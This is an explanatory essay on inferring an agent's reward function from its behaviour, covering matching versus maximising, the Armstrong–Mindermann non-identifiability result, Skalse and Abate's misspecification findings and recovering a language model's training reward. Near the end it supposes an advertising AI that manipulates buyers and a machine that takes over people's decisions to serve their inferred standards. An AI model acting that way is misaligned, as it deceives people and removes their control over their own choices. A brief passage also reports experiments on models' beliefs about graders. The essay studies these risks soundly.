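The following example uses Sakai and Fukai's two-choice task but is an original illustration, not a published result. In the task, an agent that chooses option 1 with probability p gets a reward per choice of 1 − p from option 1 and 0.4 − 0.2p from option 2. The agent in this example values all rewards equally, and its learning rule leads it to match, so it settles at p = 0.75. Three observers see it choose option 1 on 75% of trials and try to infer its objective.

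One observer ignores the schedule and assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational and that each option has a fixed value. The agent chooses option 1 three times as often as option 2, so the observer infers that option 1 is better by (ln 3)/β, or about 1.1/β. But each option yields 0.25 per choice. If the agent acted on this inference and always chose option 1, it would earn nothing, because option 1 never gives a reward twice in a row.

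Another observer knows the schedule and assumes that the agent maximises. Let u₁ and u₂ be what a reward from each option is worth to the agent. Its average gain per trial is

u₁p(1 − p) + u₂(1 − p)(0.4 − 0.2p),

and at the maximum the slope of this is zero:

u₁(1 − 2p) + u₂(0.4p − 0.6) = 0.

With p = 0.75, the equation becomes −0.5u₁ − 0.3u₂ = 0. The solution is u₁ = 0.6 and u₂ = −1, up to scale. Reversing both signs would make 75% the worst split instead of the best. The observer concludes that the agent likes rewards from option 1 and dislikes rewards from option 2. At 75%, choosing option 1 more often reduces the rewards from both options, so a maximiser that wanted both would choose it less. The agent doesn't, and this observer can explain that only by concluding that it wants less of one kind of reward.

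The last observer assumes that the agent matches, so that u₁(1 − p) = u₂(0.4 − 0.2p). At p = 0.75 this gives 0.25u₁ = 0.25u₂, and the observer correctly infers that the agent values both rewards equally.

All three accounts fit the data perfectly, but their predictions differ if the schedule changes. Suppose the options now give a reward with fixed probabilities, 30% for option 1 and 60% for option 2.

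| Observer's assumption | Inferred values | Predicted choices on the new schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, schedule ignored | Option 1 better by 1.1/β | Option 1 on 75% of trials |
| Maximising | Likes rewards from option 1, dislikes those from option 2 | Option 1 every time |
| Matching | Values both equally | Nearly always option 2, once it has adjusted |

The observer who assumes matching is right only because that assumption is correct. A maximiser that had no memory and valued rewards from both options equally would choose option 1 on 25% of trials, and this observer would wrongly infer that it valued rewards from option 1 less than half as much as those from option 2.

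### Any reward function fits any behaviour

These observers considered only a few explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine an observer who considers every possible explanation. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the agent's policy π and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

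"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. It proves that an observer who knows only the policy π can't rule out any reward function, because some planner produces π whatever the reward function is. For example, a pigeon that eats grain could have a reward function that penalises eating grain, if its planner minimises reward.

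The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. But three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit any behaviour. For a pigeon, they are:

- The pigeon wants nothing, so R = 0, and its planner produces these pecks regardless of what it wants.
- The pigeon wants to make exactly the pecks it makes. It gets a reward of 1 for each of them and 0 for anything else, and its planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
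- The pigeon hates making exactly the pecks it makes. It gets −1 for each of them and 0 for anything else, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running the planner from the simplest pair that fits the pigeon's behaviour on that pair's reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. None of the three can therefore be much more complex than the simplest pair.

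The pair of planner and reward function that we would recognise as true is probably more complex than others that fit the same behaviour, because it has to separate preference from bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe fully what these people wanted, we would have to know how much of each price was a mistake, and their choices alone don't show that.

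Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't let an observer distinguish an agent's objective from its opposite. If someone wants to be healthy but often eats badly, their behaviour fits equally well with wanting to be ill and often failing by eating well. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes hardly any extra code.

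The theorem about reward functions is certain and easy to prove. The argument about simplicity is less secure, because it holds only for programming languages in which the extra lines are few, and because the greater complexity of the true pair is a conjecture with informal support. Still, counting running time as well as program length does not remove the problem. More data does not help either, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

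This could matter a great deal for a machine that tries to act on someone's behalf, because if it can't rule out any reward function, whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible.

### What the right model leaves open

Choosing a behavioural model excludes most of these pairs. Skalse and Abate worked out what remains uncertain when the model is right and the observer has unlimited data.

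With a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy agent, two kinds of change to the reward function leave behaviour exactly as it was. One is potential shaping, which replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state and pays for it on leaving, and the two cancel after discounting. The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin might get 1 whichever way it lands, or 2 for heads and nothing for tails.

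Neither change affects how any two policies compare, so the observer can recover the agent's whole ranking of policies. That ranking is enough to choose well on the agent's behalf in the same environment.

An optimal agent's choices reveal less about its objective than a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices do. If a person always takes an apple when there is also bread and cheese, we can't tell which of the other two they would take if the apples ran out. If they were Boltzmann-rational and chose apples 80% of the time, bread 15% and cheese 5%, we could infer that they would usually take bread.

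Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models can guarantee that the inferred reward function leads to the best policy in a new environment if the transition probabilities differ even slightly. In the coin example, if the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the second reward function would be worth 1.8 per toss and the first would still be worth 1. The same problem arises if the discount factor changes, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect the next state.

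### Which mistakes an observer can afford

No model of a person or an animal is exactly right. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a model robust to an error if an observer who makes that error still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the two functions rank all policies in the same order, or only that they have the same best policies.

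| Model the observer assumes | Errors that leave the ranking of policies right | Errors that leave the best policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The wrong β | Any error, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | The wrong α | A wider class that is hard to describe simply |

The second row shows that an observer can learn what is best for a person without knowing the exact pattern of their mistakes, as long as the person's most frequent choice in each situation is the best one. Systematic biases can break this condition, as matching does in the two-choice task. The agent chooses option 1 on 75% of trials whatever its last choice was, although an agent that remembered its last choice would do best to alternate.

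These results also assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's discount factor. None of the three models is robust to an error in either.

### How a small error becomes a large one

A small error in the discount factor an observer assumes can lead to a large error in the reward function they infer. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper shows that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5.

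Potential shaping changes an agent's rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Suppose an animal with a discount factor of 0.90 always goes straight to food worth 1 instead of taking a two-step detour. Both steps of the detour may be worth 0. Or the first may be worth 900 and the second −1,000, for a discounted total of 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. The animal would behave the same way in both cases, so an observer could not tell from its behaviour which rewards it has.

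An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.89 will calculate that the second version of the detour is worth 900 − 890 = 10, far more than the food. If that version is true, the observer will wrongly reject it, because it seems to predict that the animal would take the detour. With larger numbers, an even smaller error in the discount factor would lead to the same mistake.

Errors about the environment have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate imagine a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for any step to the right, while another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, and if the corresponding steps to the left have the negatives of these rewards, the robot behaves identically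 under both. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

Even with the right model, an observer who sees only a sample of choices can get the agent's preferences backwards. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent that values option A over option B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses A 49.75% of the time. The difference from an even split reaches twice the standard error only after about 160,000 choices. Skalse and Abate prove that any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward has this weakness. Excluding very small reward functions does not help, because adding a large shaping term can make a reward function large without changing behaviour.

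These worst-case results are less worrying for a pigeon than for reward functions in general, because a biologist has good reason to rule out a detour with a reward of 900 on one step and −1,000 on the next. The measure of distance also ignores scale, so a reversed preference counts as a complete failure even if the agent hardly cares which option it gets. An observer who can limit the possible reward functions in advance, for instance to those based on amounts of grain, may avoid the worst errors. But the true reward function must be among them, and for people we seldom know enough to be sure that it is.

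### When a bias helps the observer

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an irrational person can reveal more about their reward function than a perfectly rational one, provided that the robot observing them has the right model of the irrationality. They attribute this to biases that make the policy depend more closely on the details of the reward function. To study this, they represented various biases as changes to the Bellman optimality equation and examined what the robot could infer from the resulting behaviour.

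An informed observer can sometimes learn more about an agent's objective from matching than from maximising. In the two-choice task, a maximiser that remembers its last choice and values both rewards alternates strictly between the options whenever a reward from option 1 is worth more than 0.6 times a reward from option 2. An observer who sees it alternate learns only that this ratio is above 0.6. A matcher without memory settles where u₁(1 − p) = u₂(0.4 − 0.2p), where p is the share of its choices that go to option 1, so the observer can calculate the exact ratio from p. A share of 75% means that the two rewards are worth the same, and a share of 80% means that a reward from option 1 is worth 1.2 times as much. When the rewards are worth the same, the matcher earns less than half as much as the maximiser.

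With the wrong model, the advantage disappears, so Chan and colleagues stress that the observer has to account for the bias correctly. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored learning the biases from data instead of specifying them by hand. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also means that a learner can't work out both the model and the reward function from the same behaviour alone. It needs other information, such as examples in which it already knows what the person wanted.

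### Tests that separate the candidates

An experimenter can learn more than a passive observer by changing the schedule, because rival explanations may then predict different choices. Suppose a matcher, a maximiser and a habit-follower each choose between two interval options, whose chances of filling with a reward are 0.3 and 0.1 per trial. All three choose the poorer option 21% of the time. The matcher and the maximiser agree because matching is the best random strategy on such schedules. The habit-follower reached this split through some other process and now repeats it regardless of what its choices earn.

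Now the experimenter replaces the richer option with a ratio option that pays 20% of the time. The table shows how each agent should respond to the remaining interval option.

| Test | Matcher | Maximiser | Habit-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent adjust to the new schedule | Rises from 21% to 44% | Falls from 21% to 14% | Stays near 21% |
| Make it practise the best split, 14%, and then let it choose freely | Drifts up to 44% | Stays at 14% | Stays near 14% |
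| Turn on a light whenever a reward is waiting at the interval option | Learns to choose it only when the light is on, about 10% of the time | The same | Ignores the light |
| Show it, before it chooses again, that the interval option no longer pays | Continues until its choices go unrewarded | Stops at once | Continues even then |

Changing the schedule distinguishes all three agents, because the matcher and the maximiser move in opposite directions from the same starting point. Once the agents have settled, 50 choices would usually be enough to identify the matcher, but telling the maximiser (14%) from the habit-follower (21%) would take a few hundred.

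The matcher can't be described as a maximiser that values rewards from the two options differently, because no single set of values explains its behaviour on both sets of schedules. At 44%, one more ratio choice adds five times as many rewards as one more interval choice, so a maximiser would choose this way only if it valued a reward from the interval option five times as much. With those values, it would have given the interval option 45% of its choices on the original schedules, but the matcher gave it 21%.

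Watching the agent learn adds evidence that its final choices can't provide. A maximiser may fail to find the best split between options, but it has no reason to drift away from a good one. Heyman and Herrnstein's pigeons did drift away from a good split.

A light that comes on when a reward is waiting can be used to test why an agent matches. If the agent matches because it can't tell when a reward is waiting, it should stop matching once the light is added, but an agent with a fixed policy of dividing its choices in proportion to the income from each option, as Gallistel proposed for rats, might keep matching.

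Real animals may not fit neatly into one column. A habit can copy choices that working memory makes, as in Collins's account of human learning. An agent that learned this way would eventually follow the light too, so an experimenter would have to measure how fast its choices changed, or give it more to remember than its working memory could hold.

### Changing what the agent believes

Agents with different goals can take the same action if their beliefs also differ. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls rather than folding.

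When Alice calls Bob's bet in poker, she may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but either could lead her to call. If she could see that Bob's hand was weaker than hers, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted to flatter him.

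If Alice were a computer program, an observer could also read her code. If the program calculates its chances from the cards and calls when they are good, its objective seems to be to win money. If it judges Bob's hand from his behaviour and calls when it expects to lose, its objective seems to be for Bob to win. This works only if the observer correctly identifies what each part of the program represents, which is harder with a brain or a neural network than with labelled code.

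Work on language models has used both methods. In 2026, Højmark and colleagues gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what graders reward, and Anthropic suppressed a model's internal representation of its grader. In both cases the model's behaviour changed.

To interpret even the experiment on beliefs, we have to assume that a model becomes more likely to do something when it learns that doing so will get it what it wants. A model that wanted its grader to be displeased, and always did the opposite of what would achieve this, would behave in exactly the same way. We reject that explanation because of what we assume about agents, not because of anything in the data.

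### Recovering a language model's training reward

A language model's training can give an observer information that is seldom available for an animal. If developers fine-tuned the model with a KL penalty of weight β, an observer with access to both the original model π₀ and the trained model π can work backwards from the formula for the best policy. The difference in reward between two answers is

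r(x) − r(y) = β[log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

If training raises one answer's probability from 10% to 50% and lowers another's from 10% to 5%, the first answer's reward is higher by β ln 10, or about 2.3β.

An observer who looked only at the trained model could badly misjudge its rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues' 2025 analysis implies that two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities they had in the original model. If that ratio was 9 to 1, an observer who treated the trained model as an ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent would infer a reward difference of 2.2β that doesn't exist. The observer who ignored the schedule in the two-choice task made much the same mistake by treating a choice share as a direct measure of preference.

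The correct calculation recovers the reward that developers used in training, but only if training came close to the best policy. It doesn't reveal the model's own objective. For the agent that ran past the coin, a similar calculation on the training levels could not have distinguished a reward for coins from a reward for going right, because the two always occurred together.

### Assumptions that observation can't supply

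Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that someone wanted one thing and did another by mistake. People often agree on these judgements, so they must share many of the assumptions behind them, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

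If we make the modest assumptions that a hungry pigeon wants grain and values it equally whichever key delivers it, we can dismiss all three absurd pairs and the conclusion that the bird dislikes rewards from one option. That leaves the question of how the bird learns, which we can answer by experiment. If we instead assumed that all behaviour maximises something, we would have to explain each failure to maximise grain as a further preference.

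When the agent is a person, the assumptions are harder to choose and have larger consequences, particularly if the observer is a machine that also acts. An advertising system might manipulate people into buying a product and then infer from their purchases that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a machine that has inferred a person's standards correctly could have a reason to take over their decisions. If the person's own choices, mistakes included, achieve 60% of what they could by those standards, a machine trying to maximise that percentage would do better by choosing for them. To prevent this, its designers would also have to build in the assumption that people's control over their own choices matters.
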